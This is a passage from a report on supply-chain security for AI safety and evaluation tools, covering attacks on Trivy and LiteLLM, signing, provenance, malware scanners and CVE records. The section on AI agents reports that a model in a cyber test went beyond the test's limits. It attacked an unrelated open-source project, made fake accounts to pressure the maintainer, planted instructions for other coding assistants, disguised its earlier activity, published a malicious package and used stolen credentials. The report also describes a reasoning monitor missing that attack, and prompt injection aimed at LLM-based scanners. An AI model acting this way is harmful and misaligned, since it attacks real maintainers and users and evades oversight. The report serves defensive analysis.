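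Aqua says it had contained the attack on Trivy by about 20:38 on 19 March, but by its own figures trivy-action remained dangerous for another nine hours. Docker's much longer period includes the attackers' return on 22 March and may also include hours before then when no malicious version was available.

The number of victims is even less certain. Kaspersky reports that experts consider more than 20,000 repositories potentially vulnerable, but some of these may never have run the malicious code. It also reports that the attackers claim to have stolen data on more than half a million accounts, a figure they have reasons to exaggerate. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 had about 49,000 downloads in two hours, so the March versions probably had tens of thousands too. Downloads overstate the number of victims, though, because automated systems often fetch the same package many times.

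Some victims never chose to install LiteLLM. It could have come with garak, for example, if the installer picked the newest version that morning. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because its developers had pinned the dependencies.

Robert (2026), a critic of Aqua's response, accepts that the first warnings came quickly but complains that useful detail took thirteen days. A registry shouldn't wait that long to put a warning on a listing, because users need to replace stolen keys within hours. LiteLLM also had trouble cleaning up after the March attack or a later one. It blamed the October release on a key it had failed to revoke, a mistake much like Aqua's on 1 March.

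### Why attackers want scanners and evaluation tools

The attackers targeted Trivy because people run it in build pipelines, which often hold the keys used to publish software. A single compromised scanner can therefore give attackers a way into many other projects.

Evaluation tools are in a similar position because they use API keys, and LiteLLM may hold keys for several AI companies. A thief can use these keys to run up large bills or sell access. A laboratory testing an unreleased model may also run its evaluation harness on a machine that can reach the model's weights, which are worth far more than the keys.

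These tools also do things that would look suspicious in other software. A scanner reads files all over a computer, and garak contains hundreds of hostile prompts. When one of them triggers a security alert, the user may assume that it is working as intended.

Security scans are worth running, but the scanner shouldn't be able to reach anything valuable. By its own account, LiteLLM would have been safer in March if it had not run its scan. It has since begun running its tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, and replacing its permanent publishing credentials with ones that soon expire. This takes some work to set up, but it leaves volunteers with fewer secrets to protect.

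### AI agents as contributors

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that nobody had told it to attack. The UK AI Security Institute was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Mythos 5 looked for another way to complete its task and targeted the project, which was unrelated to the test.

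AISI's later account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), says Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack that reaches its victims through software they already trust. The model proposed a malicious code change and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the maintainer challenged the model, it replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". The model then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

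This was the worst case, but not the only one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

As in the xz attack, fake accounts pressured a maintainer to accept an outsider's work. The main difference is that Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years before adding the backdoor, whereas the model's attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The haste probably made the maintainer's decision easier, because the account had no record of good work like the one that gave Collin reason to trust Jia Tan.

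Speed also makes such attempts easier to repeat. Few people would spend two years on one compression tool, but someone with enough computing power could have agents approach hundreds of projects in the same week, and only one tired reviewer would need to say yes. The institute's test doesn't show that a model could keep up a false identity for years. However, one agent left accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so a false identity can outlast the agent that created it.

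Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as part of the simulation. To test whether this confusion explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

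The same researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or less. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model said its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect a test.

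When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, its stated reasons were mostly practical. In one run it couldn't get an e-mail account or pass GitHub's test for human users. Such obstacles seem worth having, but an earlier test by Anthropic shows that they aren't reliable.

In that test, Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that it did. The model found a fictional company's setup instructions for new staff, which included installing a PyPI package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an e-mail address to register with PyPI, and after failing to get a phone number for one e-mail provider, it found another provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

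Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installs Python packages to check them for malware. The scanner was another security tool with access to valuable credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's other systems.

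Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic later judged the behaviour misaligned because the model had dismissed strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the attack, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

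Registries that use AI reviewers have a similar problem. For example, an attacker could submit an eval to the Inspect Evals Register that includes text designed to convince Claude that the code is harmless. The human who makes the final decision should look at what the code does before reading any explanation of it, including the AI reviewer's.

### Approval, waiting periods and restricted contributors

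Projects can require a second person to approve each release, users can wait before they install new versions, and maintainers can limit who may propose changes. Each of these would have stopped some of the attacks:

| Attack | Second person approves releases | Users wait a week | Only approved contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | Only if that person had examined the release archive | No, discovery took 34 days | No, Jia Tan would have qualified |
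| event-stream | Unlikely, since the owner had lost interest | No, discovery took over six weeks | No, the owner gave the attacker full rights |
| trivy-action | Yes, if moving a tag also needed approval | No, the version numbers were old | No, the attackers used trusted access |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, if PyPI had enforced it | Yes | No, the attackers used real credentials |
| Malicious package by Mythos 5 | No, the model owned the package | Yes, PyPI removed it within about an hour | No, for the same reason |
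| Code change by Mythos 5 | The maintainer refused it anyway | No release to wait for | Yes, for a new account |

Release approval works best against stolen credentials, because the thief has to deceive or compromise a second person. But it has to apply to every way of publishing. If LiteLLM had required two approvals in its own pipeline but left a permanent PyPI key in use, the attackers could still have uploaded their versions the same way.

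The time a second person must spend on reviews depends on how often a project releases. The Inspect Evals package went from version 0.22.0 to 0.30.0 in 59 days, or about one release a week. At half an hour per release, reviews would take about 25 hours a year. A funded team could manage this, but the many maintainers who work alone can't. Urgent fixes would also have to wait if the second person was asleep or on holiday. Under that pressure, people tend to approve releases without checking them, and the rule then protects against little except a stolen password.

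Waiting periods require much less work from volunteers, since users can set many installers to ignore recent releases. Dholakia and Jaff plan to add a waiting period before LiteLLM upgrades its own dependencies. Maintainers may get a few more reports of faults they have already fixed. The drawback is larger for users, who also wait for security fixes. They can make an exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix. The exception should therefore depend on a warning from someone outside the project.

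Malware can still be found when most users wait to install new releases, because security companies examine new packages immediately and some users will always want the latest version. Waiting does remove some chances to catch it, since FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack by running the package. A week is probably a reasonable default for evaluation tools, whose users rarely need a feature on the day it comes out. A week would not have stopped the xz backdoor, and a wait long enough to catch it would have delayed ordinary fixes by more than a month.

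Restricting who can contribute saves maintainers time at first, because they read fewer proposals from strangers. A rule like the one at Inspect Evals would keep out a new account of the kind Mythos 5 created, but fake accounts could still pressure a maintainer through comments. Someone also has to decide whom to approve, and a patient attacker will look like a good candidate.

The rule can also make it harder to replace maintainers when they leave. Most future maintainers start as strangers who submit a small fix, and a project that turns them away may have nobody to take over. A project with enough reviewers could take the milder approach of inspecting newcomers' code by hand, as CRAN does. A project with one volunteer might do better to accept small, readable changes from anyone and refuse large ones from people it doesn't know, even if many accounts urge it to hurry.

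## What do signatures and automated scans prove?

A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Attackers can still get a valid signature on malicious code, so a signature doesn't prove that a file is safe to run. Registries and installers can automatically check several kinds of evidence, including signatures, and each kind proves something different.

### One release, step by step

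Suppose SafeLab, an imaginary lab, releases a guard model called guard-2. It puts the weights on Hugging Face and publishes a small npm package that lets websites send posts to the model.

SafeLab first publishes a hash of the weights file. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash, and a match means this is the file SafeLab hashed. The comparison catches a damaged download or an altered copy on another site. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder in SafeLab's account could replace both the file and its published hash, and the two would still match.

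A digital signature shows that someone with a particular key signed the hash. SafeLab signs with a key it keeps private, and users check the signature with a matching key it publishes. An intruder who can edit the download page but doesn't have the private key can no longer substitute another file without failing the check. Users still have to find out whether the public key belongs to SafeLab, and anyone who steals the private key can sign anything.

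Volunteers often struggle to keep a key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this problem by using short-lived keys tied to an online login, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes. An engineer at SafeLab logs in, receives a certificate that links a new key to the engineer's account for a few minutes, and signs the file's hash. The signature goes into a public log called Rekor. If an impostor signs a file as SafeLab, the signature will appear in the log, but someone at SafeLab has to be watching for it. The log holds signatures on harmful files too. Users also need to know which account to expect, since a valid signature from a stranger's account doesn't show that a file came from SafeLab.

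Provenance is a record of how a file was built. The most common standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), whose records cover the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. For SafeLab's npm package, the record might show that GitHub's build service built it from a particular commit in the SafeLab/guard-2 repository. A user can then read that commit and know that the package didn't come from an unknown laptop. The record doesn't show that the commit's code is harmless, or that nobody interfered with the build while it ran.

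Provenance proves less about the weights, because SafeLab probably trained the model on its own machines, and an automatic record might cover only the upload. SafeLab could write and sign its own account of the training, but no one could confirm that account from the hash of the weights.

Trusted publishing controls who can upload a new version of the package. Without it, SafeLab might keep a long-lived npm password in its build pipeline, as LiteLLM did for PyPI until attackers stole it. Trusted publishing lets SafeLab tell npm which repository and workflow file (the instructions for an automated job) may publish. npm then accepts releases from that workflow, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Each run gets a credential that expires within minutes, so there is no lasting password to steal. But anyone who can change the workflow, or get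 their own code to run inside it, can publish as SafeLab.

Some experienced maintainers prefer to publish releases by hand. OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* ranks publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with a strong two-factor login, as the most secure option today, because automated pipelines have more hidden parts. It recommends this for security-critical packages with a few trusted maintainers, which describes many safety tools. But a release published by hand usually has no provenance.

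### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and a template that adds instructions to each prompt. If SafeLab signed only the weights, an attacker could change the template and the signature would still be valid. This matters for guard models such as ShieldGemma-2B, whose accuracy depends heavily on how the instructions are worded.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes and signs the list, using either Sigstore or the developer's own key. Users who check the signature can then detect a change to any of the files.

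SafeLab's signature on guard-2 doesn't carry over to modified copies. If a volunteer compresses guard-2 to run on a laptop, the files change and the signature no longer matches. The volunteer can sign the new version, but this shows only who compressed it. A registry that lists both versions should show who signed each one.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers also sign statements about the training data, code and settings, and the results of any scans. An organisation would check these automatically and allow, quarantine or block the model. Signing would make it harder for SafeLab to change its claims later, but a signed statement can still be false. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how well the system works.

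### How common is provenance?

Few packages have provenance, though the estimates vary widely:

| Study | What it counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) | Latest releases on npm, PyPI and the main archives for Rust and Ruby | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the archive |
| Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction* | npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024 | 43% on at least one release |
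| The same | PyPI packages with at least four releases since April 2024 | 40% on at least one release |

The higher figures describe active projects, which are more likely to publish through an automated pipeline. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of randomly chosen packages had enough releases to qualify. The lower range therefore better represents a typical package, and many safety tools are probably closer to it. For example, Garak's PyPI page shows no provenance.

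There seems to be no comparable recent count for models on Hugging Face. A curator could easily count the signed models in a registry, because the OpenSSF tool saves each signature as an ordinary file that developers can upload next to the weights.

Because so few packages have provenance, a user can learn very little from its absence. A sudden loss of provenance could be more informative, since an attacker who publishes with a stolen password may skip the project's usual pipeline. Since November 2025, users of pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, have been able to make it refuse a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one.

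Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. It blocked 16 of them, 14 because of a single genuine security fix that the maintainers had published by hand. The rule also offered limited protection, since only 17.5% of the packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023 had any earlier evidence to compare with. The attackers could have got 15 of 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding the missing evidence. A simpler rule, refusing releases less than a day old, would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks.

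### Valid provenance on harmful releases

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. All of them had valid provenance naming the right repository, workflow and branch. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how this happened.

The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's permissions before anyone had accepted it. The code left altered files in a cache that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. When TanStack's release workflow next ran, it loaded those files, and the attackers' code took the workflow's identity token from the computer's memory. The attackers used the token to publish to npm and to sign the provenance.

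npm's built-in provenance meets the second level of SLSA, which requires the build to run on a hosted service that signs the provenance record. The third level also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and from the signing keys. That isolation would have blocked the altered cache, but it would not have fixed the misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in.

A much simpler check, an alert for releases from failed workflow runs, could also have warned the maintainers of the attack within minutes. Both runs that published the malicious packages failed because a test didn't pass, but by then the attackers had already used the token. Standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded.

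Three weeks later, attackers used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, side copies of the code that don't affect the main one. The packages again had valid provenance, and npm's trusted publishing accepted them. The project's protections for its main branch didn't stop the attack because the attackers never changed that branch.

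A user who accepted only releases from the main branch would probably have rejected the Red Hat packages, since provenance certificates include the branch name. But many projects sign each version under its own tag, so the name in the certificate changes every time. Santos-Grueiro found that requiring exactly the same signing identity would raise alerts on 75.8% of packages with at least two such releases. For guard-2, a workable rule might accept only SafeLab's main branch and its version tags.

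### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026, Bloom Security reported a flaw in how npm identified trusted repositories. npm recorded a repository's address, such as SafeLab/guard-2, instead of the permanent number GitHub assigns it. Bloom researcher Golan Myers compared this to "a lock that checks the address on the door", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

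Suppose SafeLab registers its repository with npm and then renames its GitHub organisation before publishing anything from there. A stranger can take the old name, create a repository called guard-2 and add a workflow file with the right filename. npm then lets the stranger's workflow publish SafeLab's package, without the stranger having stolen a password. The malicious release gets valid provenance with the address users expect.

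GitHub's identity tokens already contained the permanent numbers, but npm ignored them until a repository had published its first version. Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over, with over a million combined monthly downloads. The count excluded the heavily copied repositories whose names GitHub retires. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that Bloom tested the full attack on a package of its own. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had used the attack against a real project.

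Bloom reported the flaw to GitHub, which owns npm, on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub last replied on 8 July and didn't answer six further messages. On 2 October GitHub announced a fix. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes a release, and the first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub's statement doesn't make clear whether it also tied older arrangements that projects had already used to publish to their repositories' permanent identities.

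An AI safety registry could make the same mistake, because its listings usually identify a repository by address. If the registry also recorded the permanent number GitHub assigns to each repository, it could detect when an address leads to a different repository.

### Model files that can run code

Loading a model can be enough to infect a computer. Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which software follows when it loads the file. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that run commands, so a malicious guard model could steal a user's passwords while it is loading. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious code of this kind.

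Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors, which holds the model's numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. It has no place for instructions, so loading the file can't start a program. The protection covers only that file, and some models also come with Python code, which can do anything the user's account can do. Safetensors also doesn't help if someone has trained the model to approve a secret phrase, since that behaviour is in the numbers.

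Hubs scan uploads for known malware, passwords left in by mistake, and pickle files that call dangerous functions. A scanner that relies on a list of dangerous functions can miss any that aren't on it. An attacker may also damage a file so that the scanner can't read all of it but the loader still runs the harmful part. Tan and colleagues add that scans of a file's contents can't reliably find subtle backdoors in a model's behaviour.

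Under one proposal, an organisation would quarantine an unsigned model in a format that can run code until the developer signs it or converts it to a safer format. A registry could more simply refuse to list a pickle file when a safetensors version exists.

### When most alarms are false

Some newer scanners use a language model to judge whether code is malicious. AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent, does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent new abilities. Its false alarm rate depends on which language model the user connects. In tests with nine models, reported in Tencent's paper *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the scanner flagged between 1.20% and 18.67% of clean skills.

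Suppose a registry has 1,000 skills, 5 of them are malicious, and the scanner catches all 5. At the highest false alarm rate, the scanner also flags about 186 of the 995 clean skills. Only 5 of the roughly 191 flags, or 2.6%, are correct.

This rate is the share of clean skills that the scanner flags, not the share of flags that are wrong. Zorz (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, treats it as the latter when writing that "close to one flag in five" is a waste of time. In the example, more than 97% of flags are wrong.

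The share of flags that are right depends on how many malicious skills there are. The table again supposes that the scanner catches all of them:

| Malicious skills per 1,000 | Flags that are right, at 18.67% false alarms | Flags that are right, at 1.20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 29% |
| 50 | 22% | 81% |
| 700 | 93% | 99% |

The last row is close to Tencent's own test. The published figures fit a sample of 390 malicious skills and 166 clean ones, or about 70% malicious. That high share is why the paper can report that 92.57% of flags were correct for the model with the most false alarms. If the same scanner were used on a registry of mostly clean skills, a much smaller share of its flags would be correct.

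The false-alarm rates are also imprecise because they come from only 166 clean skills. The lowest, 1.20%, reflects two false alarms, so the true rate could easily be as high as 4%.

The paper ranks the models by F1, which can favour the wrong model for a registry. Claude Opus 4.6, ranked first, missed 0.3% of malicious skills and flagged 6.6% of clean ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranked third, missed 3.6% and flagged 1.2%. If 5 in every 1,000 skills were malicious, switching from Gemini to Claude would catch about one more malicious skill and raise roughly 325 more false alarms for every 6,000 skills scanned. That might be worthwhile if each flag takes a minute to check, but not if it takes an hour.

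Other scanners have had lower false alarm rates in tests, but the tests may have been too easy. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged none of 270 clean skills and caught 250 of 270 malicious ones. The researchers generated the clean skills to contain no malicious behaviour, and they accept that real skills would be a harder test, since legitimate skills often run other programs and use the internet.

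*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) compared detectors on 9,740 skills from 13 public sources. Detectors trained on some of the sources did much worse on the others, flagging too many clean skills. Existing scanners had fewer false alarms, but largely because they missed more malicious skills. A low false alarm rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of malicious skills the scanner catches.

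Attackers can also write text in a skill that tells the scanner's language model to ignore the problem. AI-Infra-Guard's developers separate the skill's text from their own instructions and tell the model to treat that text as data, but they told Zorz that this is "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee". The scanner is free, so an attacker can download it and keep changing a malicious skill until it passes.

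### The Rust Foundation's trial

In November 2026, the Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust, began scanning every new package, or crate, in the language's package archive with a decision model, a kind of AI model that gives a score instead of writing text. The score, from 0 to 1, estimates whether the crate is malicious. The scanner can't remove crates itself. If the score is high enough, a person reviews the crate and decides what to do.

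Rust Foundation's *Needles, Haystacks, and Numbers Between 0 and 1* gives results for 135,548 crate files published from 11 to 19 November:

| Minimum score for a flag | Crates flagged | Confirmed malicious | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 332 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 84 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 31 | 4 | 13% |

The foundation's counts are slightly inconsistent. At the lowest threshold, it lists 240 false positives and leaves 88 flagged crates unexplained, but its percentages count those 88 as false alarms too.

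Even counting those 88, the scanner flagged about 0.24% of the crates not known to be malicious, a fifth of the lowest false alarm rate in Tencent's test. But 99% of its flags were wrong, because it found only one malicious crate in about 34,000. At Tencent's highest false alarm rate, the reviewers would have had more than 25,000 flags to read in nine days.

Raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.6 cut the number of flags by 90% and still caught all four malicious crates. But four is a small sample, and the next malicious crate could easily score 0.5 and be missed. The trial also can't show how many malicious crates scored below 0.35, because crates below that score didn't go to a reviewer.

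### What the two methods save

The foundation's results are still useful to reviewers. If each file takes 20 minutes to review, reading all 135,548 would take about 45,000 hours, compared with about 110 hours for the 332 flagged at the lowest threshold and 10 hours for the 31 flagged at the highest. A small team could review those 31 and would have found four malicious crates that might otherwise have stayed up for weeks. A scanner whose flags are wrong 87% of the time can be well worth running if the flags go to a reviewer and don't trigger automatic removals.

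Even simple checks can help. Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security work, describes a check on the Rust archive for new packages with names close to existing ones. In almost 18 months, the check found only four malicious packages as they were published, but it needs little computing power and the team could respond almost immediately.

Registries can also scan a release before anyone can install it. npm lets maintainers upload a release to a waiting area and approve it later. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that maintainers can now approve it only after npm's malware scan has finished. This delays the release slightly, but a scan after publication may come too late to protect the first users.

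Signatures and provenance can rule out an impostor who doesn't control SafeLab's repository, and a file that someone altered after SafeLab signed it, but they can't show that SafeLab's package is safe. A reviewer who has read the code at one commit can also use provenance to confirm that the package came from that commit, instead of inspecting the finished file from scratch. Most of this checking is automatic and takes users almost no effort once their installer supports it.

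Each method can also catch some attacks that the other misses. The TanStack packages had valid provenance, but a scan might have caught their malicious code. If a stranger uploads a harmless-looking copy of guard-2 with a backdoor in its weights, a scan will probably miss it, but users who check for SafeLab's signature will know that the file isn't SafeLab's. Neither method would help if SafeLab had unknowingly trained guard-2 on data an attacker had tampered with, because the signature would be genuine and the file would contain nothing a scanner could detect.

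## Why do vulnerability records go out of date or go unread?

A tool can pass every check when a registry lists it and still turn out months later to have a serious flaw. Users then depend on a chain of public records to learn about the flaw, and a warning can stall at several points in that chain.

### From a report to a warning

Suppose a researcher finds that a red-teaming tool runs any code an attacker hides in a test file. A warning normally reaches users in five steps:

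1. The researcher tells the tool's maintainers, and someone requests a CVE number. Many organisations can issue these, including GitHub. The issuer can reserve a number while the details are still private.
2. The issuer publishes a record in the CVE List. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the CVE programme with funding from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.
3. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies the record. The NVD belongs to NIST, the US standards agency. Its analysts can add a severity score from 0 to 10, the type of weakness and a list of affected products in a standard format, which NIST calls enrichment.
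4. GitHub's Advisory Database and OSV match the flaw to a package name and version numbers. OSV collects entries from other databases, including GitHub's and one that the Python community runs, and publishes them in a single format.
5. A program such as pip-audit or GitHub's Dependabot compares those versions with the ones a user or project has installed, and warns about any match.

The order can vary, since GitHub often has an entry before the CVE List does. The last step happens only if somebody runs such a program. A plain list of links is not part of this process, so its entry for a tool doesn't change when a flaw becomes public.

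The CVE List nearly stopped growing in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to expire. MITRE said it would add no new records after 16 April and warned of damage to national databases, security tools and incident response, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). CISA extended the contract the night before, as CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports. CISA and MITRE have since agreed a contract with no imminent expiry date, according to Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Brumfield's unnamed sources say the programme now appears to have a protected place in CISA's budget.

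If the money had run out, GitHub and OSV could have kept issuing warnings under their own numbers, but it would have been harder to tell when two entries described the same flaw.

### How the NVD fell behind

The NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there". NIST (2026) says that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new CVEs that year.

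On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026) lists three kinds of flaw that it still enriches: those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, those in software that federal agencies use, and those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. NIST aims to enrich the exploited ones within a day. Other new flaws still get an NVD page, but NIST labels them "Not Scheduled", and it has moved the unenriched backlog from before March 2026 into the same category. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the issuer has supplied one.

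NIST argues that it should spend its limited time on the flaws that could do the most widespread damage while it builds automated systems to handle more. It accepts that its criteria may miss some serious flaws, and lets anyone e-mail a request for enrichment.

Critics think NIST has hidden its backlog by renaming it. jericho.blog's *NVD Gives Up* (2026) reports that the number of records "Awaiting Analysis" fell from over 32,000 to just over 3,000, apparently because the rest became "Not Scheduled". NIST has no plan to process those records, which cover more than two years of disclosures. It drew a similar complaint in 2025, when it marked over 80,000 older records as "Deferred". Wenzel, in *NIST's New Deferred CVE Status*, warned that this created new risks for organisations that relied mainly on the NVD. Wenzel works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and gains customers when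 the free source gets worse.

The critics are right that relabelling records "Not Scheduled" analysed nothing, but it was at least more honest than leaving them "Awaiting Analysis" for years. NIST could hardly have kept up with the surge that followed. In April, Infosecurity Magazine cited a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs for 2026. The count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). At its 2025 pace, NIST would have enriched about 37,000 records by then and left more than 60,000 untouched. Clubic reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. It also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which supports NIST's decision to set priorities.

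Small AI safety tools will usually rank near the bottom of those priorities. Few of them are likely to count as critical software, and CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only once there is evidence that someone has exploited it. A registry of such tools therefore can't assume that the NVD will supply a severity score or a list of affected versions.

### One flaw in several databases

Guardrails AI, a Python framework that checks the inputs and outputs of AI applications, is on ROOST's list, *awesome-safety-tools*. Users can add checks, called validators, from the Guardrails Hub site. In May 2026, the record CVE-2026-31233 described a flaw in the command that installed validators. The command downloaded a file describing the validator, then ran whatever script that file named without checking it. An attacker who could publish on the Hub could run code on the computer of anyone who installed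 the attacker's validator.

MITRE reserved the CVE number on 9 March and published the record 64 days later, according to the history in Arawa's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026). The table compares that record with NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail* (2026) and the Python community's entry in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026).

| Database | Date of entry | Affected versions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE List | 12 May 2026 | Up to 0.6.7 in the description, but "n/a" in the version field | 9.8, which CISA added on 14 May |
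| NVD | 12 May 2026 | Up to 0.6.7 in the description | No score from NIST |
| Python advisory database | 29 June 2026 | Every release from 0.1.0 to 0.6.7 | 9.8 |

The blank fields matter because a scanner can't compare an installed package with "n/a". Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) shows that the vendor and product fields were also empty, so someone had to work out from the description that it referred to the PyPI package guardrails-ai. A scanner that relied only on the Python database would have raised no warning for 48 days after the flaw became public. Vulners' *Guardrails AI contains a code injection vulnerability in its Hub package installation* (2026) dates GitHub's entry 14 minutes after the NVD's. An entry made that quickly was probably copied automatically, so its time may not show when GitHub matched the flaw to the right package.

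Since August 2026, the NVD's pages have also shown the affected versions from the original CVE record. This helps when the issuer has filled them in, but in this case the page would only repeat the "n/a".

The severity score is also doubtful. CISA rated the vulnerability 9.8 on the assumption that the victim doesn't have to do anything, but the attack works only when somebody installs a malicious validator. Changing that assumption would reduce the score to 8.8. The Python entry repeats the higher figure, so two databases that agree on a score may have taken it from the same source.

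It is also unclear which version is safe. The Python entry lists 0.6.7 as the last affected version but lists no fixed one. A user who upgrades to a later version will stop getting warnings, whether or not the maintainers fixed the problem. The installation command was still in use well after 0.6.7. In its guide to version 0.11.0, Guardrails AI told users to install validators from PyPI instead and set 6 August 2026 as the final cutoff for the old registry. This change should have closed this route of attack, but the vulnerability records above don't include it.

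### Advice that expires

The same week, on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, on PyPI. Researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI blocked the package. GitHub's reviewed advisory, also in OSV as *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), is dated 19 May. Its deadline for users to replace their Guardrails Hub keys was 2 p.m. on 13 May, six days earlier.

The CVE record, MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), followed on 5 June, 25 days after the attack. By then the maintainers had released a clean version, 0.10.2, which both the record and NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail* recommend. But the OSV copy, last changed on 19 May, has the older advice that no fixed version exists and users should go back to 0.10.0. In late June, GitLab's advisory database still listed no solution. Both old and new advice would have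 got users off the malicious version, but someone reading only the older entries might have thought the problem was still unresolved.

CISA's assessment of the malicious release, added on 8 June, gives its exploitation status as "none". An attacker had published the malware, so "none" presumably means that CISA had no evidence of harm to users. A curator who looked only at flaws marked as exploited would have missed the release.

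Some entries arrive much later. CVE-2024-45858, a flaw in Guardrails AI, let an attacker run code through a malicious XML file. The CVE record came out in September 2024, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432* (2026) shows that the Python database didn't add the flaw until July 2026, nearly 22 months later. That entry lists the severity as 8.8, while a Chinese vulnerability site's page, *Guardrails AI*, lists it as 7.8.

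### Can a guard model's blind spot get a CVE record?

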